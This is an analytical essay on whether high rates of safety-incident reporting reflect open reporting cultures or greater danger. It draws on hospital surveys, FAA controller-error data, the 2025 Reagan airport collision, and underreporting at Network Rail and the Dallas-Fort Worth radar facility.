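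This is weak evidence that frequent reporting signals danger, because only eight nurses were in the group with 21 or more reports and the 95% interval around the 4.6 runs from 1.04 to 20. Ratings also did not fall steadily as reports rose. Nurses who had reported 11 to 20 events had the best odds of a favorable rating, at 5.6 times the odds of the group with 21 or more. The heaviest reporters may have worked in the worst conditions, or a few unhappy nurses may have reported a great deal.

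In the survey of Spanish surgical departments in *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, 68% of the staff in the analysis of safety grades gave their department at least 8 out of 10 for safety, yet 71% of respondents had reported no incident in the past year. Favourable views of teamwork across units, communication, management support and organisational learning were each associated with a high grade, but none was associated with more reporting.

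Favourable views of organisational learning were even associated with less reporting. Someone who answered all the questions on it favourably had about 61% lower odds of having reported an incident than someone who answered none of them favourably. Departments that learn well may have fewer incidents, or people who report an incident and then see nothing change may come to think less of their department's learning. The finding is fragile because the ten culture scores together did not significantly improve the prediction of who reported, and only a quarter of eligible staff took part.

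Both surveys compare individuals, many of whom share a workplace, so they are a poor test of whether open workplaces file more reports. A better test is to compare report rates with staff survey results across whole hospitals, as researchers have done in the NHS.

### Air traffic controllers after 2008

Another approach is to follow one organisation as it becomes less punitive. In July 2008, the FAA began to introduce the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), a voluntary system in which controllers can report their own errors. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), a controller files a report online, and analysts remove anything that identifies the person. A committee of three, from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight service, then decides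 unanimously whether to accept the report. Once the committee accepts it, the FAA cannot discipline the controller, though gross negligence and illegal activity don't qualify for this protection.

The programme reached every air traffic facility by October 2010, and by the end of 2011 it had collected more than 41,000 reports. Many described incidents that the FAA had no official record of. In 2010, controllers reported 5,153 incidents that were not in the official database and 2,723 that were, according to *Aviation Safety* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office.

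This is better evidence for the openness reading than most of the hospital studies offer, because one group of people reported events to a protected system that the ordinary system had missed. However, some controllers may have used ATSAP to report events they would previously have told a supervisor about. Of 253 reports classed as potentially hazardous between July 2008 and June 2011, 74 were missing from the official database, although FAA officials thought the unknown incidents were probably minor. Checking unknown incidents with the facility concerned could identify the controller to managers, so the committees did not routinely do it. This protected the confidentiality that encourages people to report, but it made their reports harder to verify.

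The controllers' union, NATCA, maintained in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that no other safety programme had found and fixed more problems since 2008. That may be true, but it concerns what the FAA learned from the reports, not what the number of reports indicates.

The official count of controller errors rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, and the FAA attributed much of the increase to ATSAP. But GAO points out that ATSAP reports aren't included in that count. The programme could even have lowered it, because controllers who file an ATSAP report have met their duty to report. If ATSAP raised the count, it must have done so indirectly, for example by making controllers more comfortable telling supervisors about errors.

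Other changes could have raised the number of recorded errors more directly. In July 2009, the FAA removed controllers' names from incidents in the official database. In fiscal year 2010, it stopped setting a maximum number of errors for each facility, a target that officials thought had led some supervisors to leave minor ones unreported. GAO's quarterly figures for towers and terminal radar facilities, which handle traffic near airports, fit the timing of these changes better than the start of ATSAP. During the programme's first year, these facilities recorded 7.7 to 9.1 errors per million operations, about the same as in the preceding months. The rate rose to 11.4 in the quarter when the FAA removed the names, and to 12.1 in the next. But ATSAP was still spreading to new facilities at the time, so the timing doesn't rule out the programme as a cause.

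The rise in real errors may also have been smaller than it looked. The 2010 total was 53% higher than in fiscal year 2009, but 2009 was an unusually good year, and the increase over the average for the previous three years was 39%. At the high-altitude centres, where automatic detection gave auditors their best evidence of a real increase, the average error rate rose by 38% in a year but by only 13% between early 2008 and early 2011. People still classify the events that the software detects, and FAA officials told GAO that even some of this increase might come from greater trust in the system, since the centres had become less likely to ask for an incident to be reclassified.

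The severity of the errors doesn't clearly show whether reporting or danger increased, either. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General counted 37 errors in the most serious category in 2009, 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The 16% increase in 2010 was much smaller than the rise in all errors, as one would expect if staff had mainly started recording minor errors they used to omit. In 2011 the total number of errors barely changed, but the most serious ones rose 28%, which looks more like growing danger. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of either change.

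The auditors also visited facilities. At seven of the ten with the largest increases, managers and controllers attributed the rise to something other than ATSAP. One of the ten was the Dallas/Fort Worth radar facility, where managers had earlier misclassified errors to keep the count down. Its count rose from 84 to 143, and some of the increase may have come from more honest classification.

A non-punitive system might also change the hazard rate itself. FAA officials told GAO that some controllers might take more risks now that they were less personally accountable, and that supervisors had fewer ways to correct them. In one case from the Inspector General's 2012 audit, a controller let a light aircraft and a Boeing 737 get dangerously close, and the facility's managers asked for extra training. The review committee refused because the controller had been certified in the position for eight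 days and so had no "performance history". In fiscal year 2011, the committees assigned training for 1.3% of about 8,500 reports. A researcher therefore can't assume that hazard stayed constant while willingness to report improved, though this evidence doesn't show that controllers became more careless.

The count had also climbed steeply before ATSAP began. *Actions to Reduce Operational Errors and Deviations Have Not Been Effective* (2000), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, described a 51% rise, from 764 errors to 1,154, and told the FAA to treat the problem as urgent.

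The FAA eventually agreed that ATSAP was only one of several factors in the later rise. In April 2013, Guzzetti told a Senate committee on behalf of the Inspector General's office that the reason for the increases was unknown (*FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives*, 2013). The FAA had no reliable baseline for how often aircraft got too close, and its staff investigated only some of the alerts from the new detection software.

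In January 2012, the FAA also changed what it counted, replacing "operational errors" with a category that could include other losses of separation. Guzzetti's office calculated that errors in fiscal year 2012 might have reached 2,509 but couldn't confirm the figure. AVweb's figure for the same year, 4,394, is 75% higher, and the broader category may account for some of the difference.

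## Whether report rates predict deaths and accidents

Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than near misses, so researchers can use deaths to check what a high rate of near-miss reports indicates. If it mainly reflects danger, the workplaces that file the most reports should also have the most deaths. They should have the fewest if it mainly reflects openness and open workplaces are safer.

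### Deaths in English hospitals

Howell and colleagues compared report rates with standardised mortality across 148 acute hospital trusts, the NHS organisations that run England's general hospitals. Standardised mortality is the number of patients who died up to 30 days after discharge divided by the number expected given their diagnoses, ages and other illnesses. The data included 399,751 reports for 2011, and the median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions.

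The rank correlation was −0.01. With about 148 trusts, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.15, so a strong relationship in either direction is unlikely. Patients' ratings of their care had no clear relationship with report rates either (correlation 0.09). Random variation in report counts can't explain these results, because the average trust filed about 2,700 reports, enough to make its rate accurate to within a few per cent.

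Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) had already looked for a link between high report rates and poor outcomes in data from the early years of the national reporting system and found none. According to Howell and colleagues, Hutchinson's team thought this was almost certainly because hospitals were reporting so little. If so, a link should have appeared as reporting grew. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013, but the correlation for 2011 was still almost exactly zero.

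Differences between hospitals in the fraction of incidents they report can hide a link between report rates and deaths or accidents, but low reporting alone would not. Those differences can persist while reporting grows everywhere. The national count of reports from English hospitals rose sixteenfold in a decade mostly because the reporting system spread, not because hospitals became that much more dangerous.

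Mortality is an imprecise measure of safety, however, because many hospital patients die of their illness whatever the staff do. Howell and colleagues cite a study that found only a weak association between this mortality index and the proportion of deaths that were avoidable. Their own result is a good reason not to use report rates to find hospitals with high mortality, though it is weaker evidence about hazards that injure patients but seldom kill them.

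### What hospital staff said about reporting

The same study compared report rates with the NHS staff survey, which a median of 399 people per trust had answered.

| Survey question | Correlation with report rate | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trust encourage reporting? | 0.26 | Yes |
| Does it tell staff about incidents? | 0.23 | Yes |
| Do staff hear about changes made after reports? | 0.20 | Yes |
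| Have you reported an incident in the last month? | 0.18 | Yes |
| Does it punish people involved in incidents? | −0.18 | Yes |
| Does it keep reports confidential? | 0.17 | Yes |
| Does it act to prevent further incidents? | 0.13 | No |
| Have you seen any incidents in the last month? | 0.09 | No |
| Does it treat staff involved in incidents fairly? | 0.07 | No |

Report rates were higher where staff said their trust encouraged reporting, but were not clearly related to whether staff had seen incidents. This is what one would expect if trusts differ more in how readily their staff report than in how much goes wrong. It is probably the best evidence from comparing whole hospitals that high report rates reflect openness.

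The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, because their rough 95% intervals, 0.10 to 0.40 and −0.07 to 0.25, overlap a good deal. The question about seeing incidents is also crude, because a nurse who saw one incident in the month and a nurse who saw ten would both answer yes. Even the question about *reporting* an incident had a correlation of only 0.18 with the report rate, though the two measure almost the same thing. If the survey measures reporting that poorly, it could easily miss a real relationship between reports and incidents seen.

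A correlation of 0.26 is also small. Squaring it gives about 0.07, so differences in how encouraged staff felt to report account for about 7% of the variation in trusts' ranking by report rate. If someone picked two trusts at random and guessed that staff felt more encouraged to report at the one with more reports, they would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures give little support to the word "usually" in the National Patient Safety Agency's claim about hospitals with more reports.

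The questions closest to Reason's idea of a safe culture, on fair treatment and on preventing further incidents, correlated even more weakly with the report rate, at 0.07 and 0.13. In this survey, the report rate reflected, if anything, whether trusts promoted reporting and kept people informed, which is narrower than safety culture.

### Lawsuits and harmful incidents

Howell and colleagues also claim in their abstract that hospitals with more reports faced fewer negligence claims and that the association was significant, which would support the openness reading, but their tables show no significant association. The correlation between report rate and claims per bed was −0.15 (*p* = 0.12). After they adjusted for staffing, mortality and other differences, the *p*-value was 0.49.

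For reports of incidents that had harmed a patient, the relationship was significant and in the opposite direction, with more reports of harm at trusts that had more claims per bed (*p* = 0.01). These hospitals may have injured more patients, some of whom sued. Howell and colleagues suggest another explanation, that staff are more likely to report harm when they expect a claim, so that there is a written account of what happened. The data can't separate the two explanations, but if the first is right, the number of reports of harm, unlike the total number of reports, is higher at more dangerous hospitals.

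Trusts with more doctors per bed had significantly fewer reports of harm, and the paper concludes that near misses stayed the same. But for each extra doctor per bed, the estimated fall was larger for all reports (2.67 per 100 admissions) than for harmful ones (1.78). The fall in all reports just missed significance because the estimate was less precise. Reports of all kinds may have fallen where there were more doctors, perhaps because care was safer or because doctors file fewer reports than other staff.

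It is hard to tell from a high number of near-miss reports whether staff report well or have more near misses to report. In hospitals, for example, pharmacy staff were the most likely to report an incident without harm. Howell and colleagues call this an excellent level of reporting and credit pharmacists' routine checks of prescriptions, but concede that pharmacies may simply have more near misses.

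### Fewer minor events and more deaths

Studies outside hospitals have found that deaths can fall as reports rise. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, major American airlines' reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 domestic flights doubled while passengers' risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level, so an analyst who expected the risk to rise in proportion to the reports would have overestimated it sixfold.

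Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang describe this divergence in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) but don't explain it. Airlines may have reported more of what went wrong, or aircraft and crews may have become better at surviving it. So much changed in American aviation over those years that we can't tell which from two national trends.

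Barnett and Wang also compared airlines with one another. In 1996 the FAA had compared them on all their accidents and incidents, which assumes that chance largely decides which events are fatal. If so, passengers on airlines with more nonfatal events should also face a higher risk of death. Barnett and Wang measured that risk as the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They counted each crash as the fraction of passengers it killed, so a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2, and divided the sum by the number of flights.

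| Nonfatal events per 100,000 departures, January 1990 to March 1996 | Correlation with risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more nonfatal events had a lower risk of death. In earlier slides with the same correlations, Barnett (1997) noted that the indicator gets worse when minor events are removed, contrary to what most people would expect. Barnett and Wang conclude that nonfatal events are valuable for learning how to prevent accidents but don't help measure how safe an airline currently is.

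Their own article contains the best reason to doubt the second half of that conclusion. Over the slightly longer period from 1987 to 1996, the large established airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in total on domestic flights. USAir's risk of death was about five times that of the others, but Barnett and Wang calculate that if all these airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance of one of them doing that badly. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

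If luck accounts for most of the differences in death risk, no indicator could predict them, however well it measured safety. The sample was also small. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so −0.34 is well within the range of chance. The table doesn't support the view that high report rates signal danger, but it is only weak evidence against it.

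The negative sign may also have a real cause. An airline whose crews are good at getting people out of a damaged aircraft will have accidents that kill nobody, and these count as nonfatal events. Airlines also fly in different conditions. Barnett and Wang found that on routes between rich and poor countries, airlines from both had about the same risk of death per flight, one in 600,000. On domestic flights, the airlines of poorer countries had 16 times the risk of those in richer ones. Much of the apparent difference between airlines may therefore come from where they fly, and a rate per flight doesn't correct for that.

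Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found the same paradox when they studied deaths at work in Finland from 1977 to 1991. In construction, a higher rate of fatal accidents was associated with a lower rate of nonfatal ones, a statistically significant relationship. The fatality rate also rose as the volume of building work fell.

They take this as support for the view that different kinds of accidents have different causes, much as Reason separates individual accidents from organisational ones. They add that the figures for nonfatal accidents also depend on the social process that produces them. For example, in a slump, a builder who is afraid of losing his job may not report a sprained wrist, and his employer may spend less on scaffolding. Recorded injuries would then fall as the sites became more dangerous. The state of the building trade would explain both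 changes, so the inverse relationship would not be evidence that minor and fatal accidents have different causes.

Fifteen years is also a very small sample, and a single year can change the correlation considerably. In Statistics Finland's figures for all industries, accidents at work fell by 16% between 1990 and 1991, from 102,664 to 85,834, while deaths at work rose from 106 to 124. The correlation between the two yearly totals from 1977 to 1991 is about −0.03, but without 1991 it is 0.23. These totals are not adjusted for hours worked, and the rise of 18 deaths is small enough to be chance. Construction is only part of the total, so its yearly deaths must be fewer and even more erratic.

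### Rising reports and falling accidents

Advocates of near-miss reporting in the chemical and oil industries point to a pattern in which reports rise while accidents fall. *The Importance of Near Miss Reporting to Further Improve Safety Performance* (1998) drew on the chemical industry's experience to argue that companies should make near-miss reporting part of their systems for preventing major accidents. Rasmussen, Drupsteen and Dyreborg (2013), in *Can We Use Near-Miss Reports for Accident Prevention?*, describe how accident rates in the Danish part of the North Sea fell over the years as near-miss reporting became more important.

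If near-miss reports prevent accidents, a rising count is a good sign. For example, a worker might report a leaking valve, and the company replaces it before anyone is burned. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia on safety at work, notes that reported near misses typically rise after a campaign to encourage reporting. But a company that runs such a campaign is probably also training its staff, replacing old equipment and watching its contractors more closely, and those measures could reduce accidents even if nobody read the reports.

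A report can prevent an accident only if others act on it. In the account Rasmussen and colleagues use, somebody has to analyse the event, plan a remedy, carry it out and check whether it worked. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), which draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, similarly divides the process into seven stages so that a site can find its weakest one. The number of reports does not show whether a site completes the later steps. A better test of whether reports prevent accidents would compare sites where reporting had risen equally but only some had fixed the problems staff reported.

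The Danish study also shows that a raw count of near-miss reports can be only loosely related to the risk of disaster. Rasmussen and colleagues started with 2,361 reports from the three companies that operated in the Danish sector. They removed 778, about a third, because they were duplicates or had nothing to do with production platforms. Of the remaining 1,583, 98 concerned gas leaks, which can lead to an explosion. If gas leaks had doubled and everything else had stayed the same, the total would have risen by only about 6%, and a modest campaign to report tripping hazards could have raised it more.

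### Close encounters at Reagan airport

Near misses over the Potomac River in Washington provide the strongest support for reading high report rates as a sign of danger. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a press release from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

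The helicopter was following Route 4, a corridor along the river where helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet. FlightGlobal reported that it was at 300 feet when it hit the jet. The route passed close to airliners' approach path to Runway 33, so safety depended on a small vertical gap and on pilots seeing each other. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists too much reliance on this visual separation among the factors investigators blamed.

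After the crash, the NTSB analysed earlier traffic at the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters, according to KBIA (2025), a Missouri public radio station. That is about 13 events a day, or one for every 62 operations. In 85 of them, or about two a month, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

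The investigators defined the 85 closest events by distance, so they almost certainly found them in recorded flight tracks. Pilots and controllers can't judge such distances to within a few feet, and people rarely file 13 reports a day. A count from flight tracks doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit an error, so even a frightened workforce would have produced the same number. For encounters that the tracking covered, the reporting fraction was therefore close to one, and the report rate was close to the hazard rate.

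These events were also precursors in the strict sense. They involved the same two kinds of traffic in the same crowded airspace, and in the closest ones, a small change in height or timing could have caused a collision. They are therefore much better evidence of the danger than a count of every mishap at an airport.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to review routes and available data regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators found that the data and repeated warnings had shown the risk increasing. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the board's final meeting that "for years, no one listened", as Skores and Muntean reported for CNN.

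This case has a weakness common in evidence gathered after a disaster, because investigators looked for near misses at the airport where the collision had happened. Judging how well such a count predicts collisions would also require counts from airports that had no collision. If many of those airports had similar counts, 15,214 encounters would be a poor guide to where the next collision would occur. Some of the encounters may also have involved aircraft correctly following their assigned routes, although that points to a fault in the routes and does not make the encounters harmless.

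Even so, the FAA didn't need to predict the date or place of a collision to act. About two encounters a month at that distance, on a fixed route, were a good reason to move the route. The case also shows how wrong it can be to take a high reporting rate as a sign of good safety culture. The records contained thousands of near misses, but the organisation responsible for the route neither analysed them properly nor acted on the warnings, which is a very clear sign of poor safety culture.

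### When counts have followed danger

Automatic detection is the clearest difference between the Reagan figures and the hospital ones. It also made the rise in controller errors at the FAA's high-altitude centres more convincing than the rise elsewhere, because a change in staff morale can't easily double a count that starts from software alerts.

Counting only serious incidents helps for a related reason, which is that hospitals vary less in the share they record. If hospitals record anywhere from 5% to 50% of their minor incidents, one hospital can have ten times the hazard of another and the same report rate. If they record between 80% and 100% of their most serious incidents, hospitals with the same report rate can differ in hazard by at most 25%. There is a hint of this in the English data, where reports of deaths had a correlation of 0.16 with trusts' mortality, on the edge of statistical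 significance, compared with −0.01 for all reports. But this is partly circular, since a hospital where more patients die also has more deaths to report.

Counting only severe events leaves fewer to count. Howell and colleagues had 688 reported deaths for 2011, fewer than five per trust, so chance must have blurred the comparison considerably. The airlines' fatal accidents were rarer still. The 85 closest encounters at Reagan are a reasonable compromise between severity and number. A count of 85 has a standard deviation of about nine, so if the danger had doubled over the next 39 months, the count would very probably have shown it. But there were only about two encounters a month, too few for comparing one month with the next.

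A count can show a trend in danger only if the reporting rules stay much the same. The FAA changed its definition of a controller error in 2012, and English hospitals were still joining the national system in its early years, so neither series reliably shows how danger changed over those periods. Norway's offshore industry has tried to keep a more consistent record. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes a project that has published annual reports since 2001, using data submitted by oil companies and rig owners, some of it required and some voluntary. The project tracks precursors of major accidents separately from injuries to individual workers.

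That separation addresses a problem from the 1990s, when companies were so fixated on injuries that kept people off work that they had a distorted picture of their safety, according to Havtil's *process for better risk management*, an article from Norway's offshore safety regulator. For its 2021 report, the project also studied how much the companies were leaving out or getting wrong. The regulator concluded that underreporting was too small to affect the findings, but it acknowledges that the quality of the figures depends entirely on the companies supplying the data they are supposed to.

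## What happens to counts when managers are judged on them

Norway's regulator relies on companies for honest figures, just as company directors rely on their managers, who may have a lot to lose from a bad figure. Campbell's law, proposed by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

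A manager who has to lower the report rate by a quarter can lower either the hazard rate or the fraction of near misses that workers report by a quarter. Making the work safer may require new equipment, more staff or a slower schedule, while a sour look when somebody asks for the form may be enough to discourage reporting. The manager could lose their job if someone discovers the concealment, but that risk is small where nobody checks.

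Chance makes hiding injuries more tempting in small workplaces. Suppose a depot averages two reportable injuries a year, and its manager wins a prize for a year without any. If injuries occur independently, the depot has about a 14% chance of winning. Making the depot a quarter safer raises the chance to 22%, so the manager would still miss the prize in most years, whereas keeping every injury out of the records would win it every year.

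The pressure can also hide real differences between workplaces. Suppose head office reprimands any depot that files more than 10 near-miss reports in a month. A depot with 10 near misses can report them all, but a depot with 30 has to leave 20 unreported to avoid a reprimand. Both will file 10 reports, even though the second depot is more dangerous and reported only a third of its near misses.

If this account is right, distortion should be worst where staff can easily hide or relabel events and nobody else would detect them. Investigators have documented two cases in detail, one involving injuries on Britain's railways and the other air traffic controllers' errors in Texas.

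### Missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's railway infrastructure, is required by law to report major injuries, such as amputations and most fractures, and lost-time injuries, which leave someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days. In April 2010, the railway regulator raised concerns that the company was reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major injury. Less serious injuries normally outnumber major ones, so it seemed that many lost-time injuries were not being reported.

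After discussions with the Unite union, Network Rail's chairman asked RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, to investigate. In its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), RSSB first had to establish what the ratio should have been under normal reporting (RIDDOR is the set of reporting regulations). Network Rail's own ratio had been between 2.6 and 4.5 to 1 in the three years before 2004/05. The ratio was about 2 to 1 for construction firms and about 3.4 to 1 for mining and utility companies. In the summer of 2010, Network Rail explained the rules to its staff and contractors again, and its ratio rose to 2.7 to 1.

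RSSB settled on a benchmark of 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for each major injury. On that basis, it estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years in the company's Maintenance and Infrastructure Projects functions. These functions had recorded 854, so RSSB put their underreporting at 37% to 42%. For the whole company, it estimated 27% to 34%.

The estimate would have been roughly half as large if the benchmark had been construction's ratio of 2 to 1. But Britain's workplace safety regulator believes that most industries underreport minor injuries too, so construction's true ratio is probably higher.

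The change after the summer of 2010 is better evidence than the comparison with other industries. In 24 weeks of 2009, staff recorded 835 injuries less serious than a major injury and classified 32 of them as reportable. In the same weeks of 2010, they recorded 801 and classified 82 as reportable. Since the total hardly changed, staff had probably been recording many of the missing lost-time injuries as something milder, rather than omitting them.

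The distortion also varied between territories. Between those two periods, the number of reportable injuries in this group rose from 8 to 10 in Network Rail's Western territory and from 4 to 29 in London North West. In 2009 Western appeared to have more such injuries, but a year later London North West had almost three times as many. These numbers are small and aren't adjusted for hours worked, but they show how uneven reporting can reverse a comparison.

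Network Rail could not fully correct its old figures because the records lacked detail and too much time had passed to ask the people involved. It searched five years of records and added only 76 lost-time injuries to its internal reports.

### How league tables, contracts and fear lowered the count

Network Rail judged safety mainly by its accident frequency rate, the number of reportable injuries per 100,000 hours worked. A death counted the same as a sprain that kept somebody off work for four days. The company introduced targets for this rate in 2004 and lowered them each year. The target for 2009/10 was 0.196 and the recorded result was 0.159, so the company set the next year's target at 0.150. When it added the injuries it knew were missing, the 2009/10 result rose to 0.18. The company had therefore based its new target partly on an undercount, which made the target harder to meet with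 honest reporting.

In October 2007, Maintenance also introduced a safety league table for its 40 local units. In the 2008/09 version, a lost-time injury took 50 points off a unit's score, but a good investigation afterwards could add up to 80. A separate scheme awarded certificates to teams that went 100, 200, 300 or 365 days without a reportable injury, and gave branded fleeces and mugs to those that reached 365. Units also earned league points for these certificates. RSSB calculated that an average unit that missed its 365-day certificate because of an injury in 2009/10 also lost 4,300 points.

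The ten lowest-ranked units had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without the points for injuries and certificates, one unit fell from 29th to 38th, which would have put it in the bottom ten.

Unit managers told RSSB that they felt great pressure from the table. Front-line staff said they paid it little attention and would not hide an accident because of it. They also mistakenly believed that reportable accidents affected a unit's position most, when managers' safety tours made up about 40% of the average score.

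Staff felt the pressure more through their managers' behavior. People who contacted RSSB's confidential reporting line described section managers who denied overtime or gave bad shifts to anyone who reported an accident. After a reportable accident, the section manager had to travel to London to see the director. Section managers expected a reprimand, though RSSB found that the meetings seemed to be group discussions of safety. Staff in the local units noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

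Other policies added to the fear of reporting. Many staff thought that time off for an injury would count against them under the sickness policy, which could lead to dismissal. Section managers said they would normally make an exception for accidents, so this fear was largely mistaken, but it could still stop people from reporting. The company was also reorganising repeatedly, and people worried that managers would select them for redundancy if they reported an accident.

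The league table can't explain most of the missing injuries, because about 80% of them were in Infrastructure Projects, which didn't use it. The table below shows lost-time injuries per major injury, after Network Rail corrected its records as far as it could.

| | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
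| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 24 weeks from summer 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

In Maintenance, most of the fall came after the league table's launch, as one would expect if the table encouraged underreporting. In Infrastructure Projects, the ratio was already low in 2005/06. Most of the people injured there worked for contractors, who had a different reason to keep their numbers down.

Network Rail considered accident frequency rates (AFRs) when it chose contractors and while they worked for it. In 2006 it suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work because of poor safety performance. Some people in the industry believed that Carillion had suffered partly because it reported honestly. One Network Rail employee described Network Rail's attitude as "if they have got a high AFR then get them off the job".

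Many contractors had so few injuries that one more could put them over their target. Some had an unwritten policy of not reporting. Others, and sometimes Network Rail itself, paid injured people to return on light duties, although by law the injury still counted if the person could not do their normal job for more than three days. Extra working hours were also sometimes assigned to a project to make its accident rate look lower.

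The workers had little protection. RSSB heard that as much as 80% of contract staff's work might be on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. A contractor could stop offering work to anyone who reported an injury. Workers also earned nothing while off sick.

Some of the underreporting was unintentional. The accident form recorded how many days the injured person had lost, but not whether they could do their normal job when they returned, so even a careful manager could miss a reportable injury. But RSSB concluded that most of the underreporting was deliberate.

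That conclusion rests on 81 interviews and 36 contacts through the confidential line. Of those 36 people, 31 believed there was underreporting, but people who believe this are more likely to use such a line. RSSB acknowledged that its sample was not statistically representative. It also learned that some line managers had deliberately kept the notice about the line from their staff, which suggests that confusion over the rules was not the only problem.

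### Bonuses, good news and mature cultures

RSSB didn't think bonuses had been a significant cause of the underreporting. No bonus at Network Rail depended directly on the accident frequency rate, but there was an indirect link because the pay committee could take safety into account and some managers' appraisals included the rate or their unit's league score. For 2009/10, the committee noted progress on safety, including a reported 30% fall in the rate that later proved inaccurate. It still cut the directors' bonuses by a fifth, mainly over safety, after the deaths of one employee and two contractors.

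RSSB's report found a weak, indirect connection between underreporting and executive bonuses, though RSSB had not looked at every contractor's bonus scheme. In a press release, Network Rail (2011) said the report had concluded there was "no link". At one contractor, a single reportable accident cut the company's bonus by 10% to 15%. But people mostly told RSSB about losing contracts, overtime or their standing with managers. A company that abolished its safety bonuses but kept those penalties might see little improvement in reporting.

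Network Rail's directors believed the falling rate showed that their safety measures were working. They had provided better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables, which should prevent more minor injuries than major ones. That would account for some of the fall in the ratio of minor to major injuries, but not for its rise from 0.6 to 2.5 in Infrastructure Projects after people heard the reporting rules again.

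Nobody formally audited the figures while the rate was falling. The regulator mentioned the falling ratio in papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 but didn't ask the company to do anything about it. Some members of the panel that reviewed RSSB's findings said the directors were more receptive to good news than bad.

RSSB argued that a target can work in a culture mature enough to learn from missed targets and manage any perverse incentives. It blamed the underreporting on the combination of Network Rail's targets and its culture, noting that some contractors had kept an open reporting culture under the same pressures. Probst and colleagues' finding that workers report more of their injuries where the safety climate is good also suggests that culture affects reporting.

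Even where the climate was good, nearly half of the injuries went unreported, so a good climate reduces underreporting but doesn't eliminate it. RSSB's argument also makes it hard to judge a culture by its count. When managers are under pressure, the count is trustworthy only if the culture is mature, and the count alone can't show whether it is.

### Reclassified errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

An injured person may later complain or need treatment. When two aircraft pass too close, the only trace may be a radar recording, so the people who interpret it have more control over the count.

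In 2004 Anne Whiteman, who worked at a radar facility directing arriving and departing aircraft near Dallas-Fort Worth airport, complained that its managers were covering up controllers' errors. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) confirmed that the managers had been underreporting errors for seven years.

A supervisor who suspected an error had to ask the controller whether the aircraft had stayed far enough apart. The matter ended there unless the controller admitted there might have been an error, and only then could the supervisor replay the radar and voice recordings. Investigators replayed the recordings of 15 suspected errors from May and June 2004 that supervisors had dismissed, and found that five were real.

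The facility recorded two errors in the first half of 2004. After its manager ordered staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error, it recorded 36 in the second half, of which 28 were moderately severe. Almost all of the rise must have come from better investigation, because the actual number of errors near Dallas is unlikely to have increased 18-fold within a few weeks.

Whiteman blamed a scheme that gave every controller four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. The Inspector General concluded that the scheme was not a material factor. It began in 2002, years after the ban on replaying recordings, and controllers earned the time off only once before the FAA abandoned the scheme. One supervisor offered another explanation. He or she recalled the previous manager saying that his own performance ratings depended on the number of errors and staff grievances.

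The FAA promised unannounced inspections for two years, but the last took place in June 2005. After that, its officials checked some radar data from Washington and Boston and asked the facility to assess itself. The facility reported "100% compliance".

By then its managers were replaying the recordings but misclassifying what they found. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's second report titled *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identified 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007. The managers had blamed pilots for 39 of them and classified the other 23 as non-events. Ten were deviations, in which a controller let an aircraft enter a colleague's airspace without proper coordination. The other 52 were operational errors, in which a controller let aircraft get too close, and 15 of these were in the two most serious categories.

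The injuries missing from Network Rail's counts were mostly minor, but serious events can also be easy to hide, because even a very close near miss leaves nobody in hospital.

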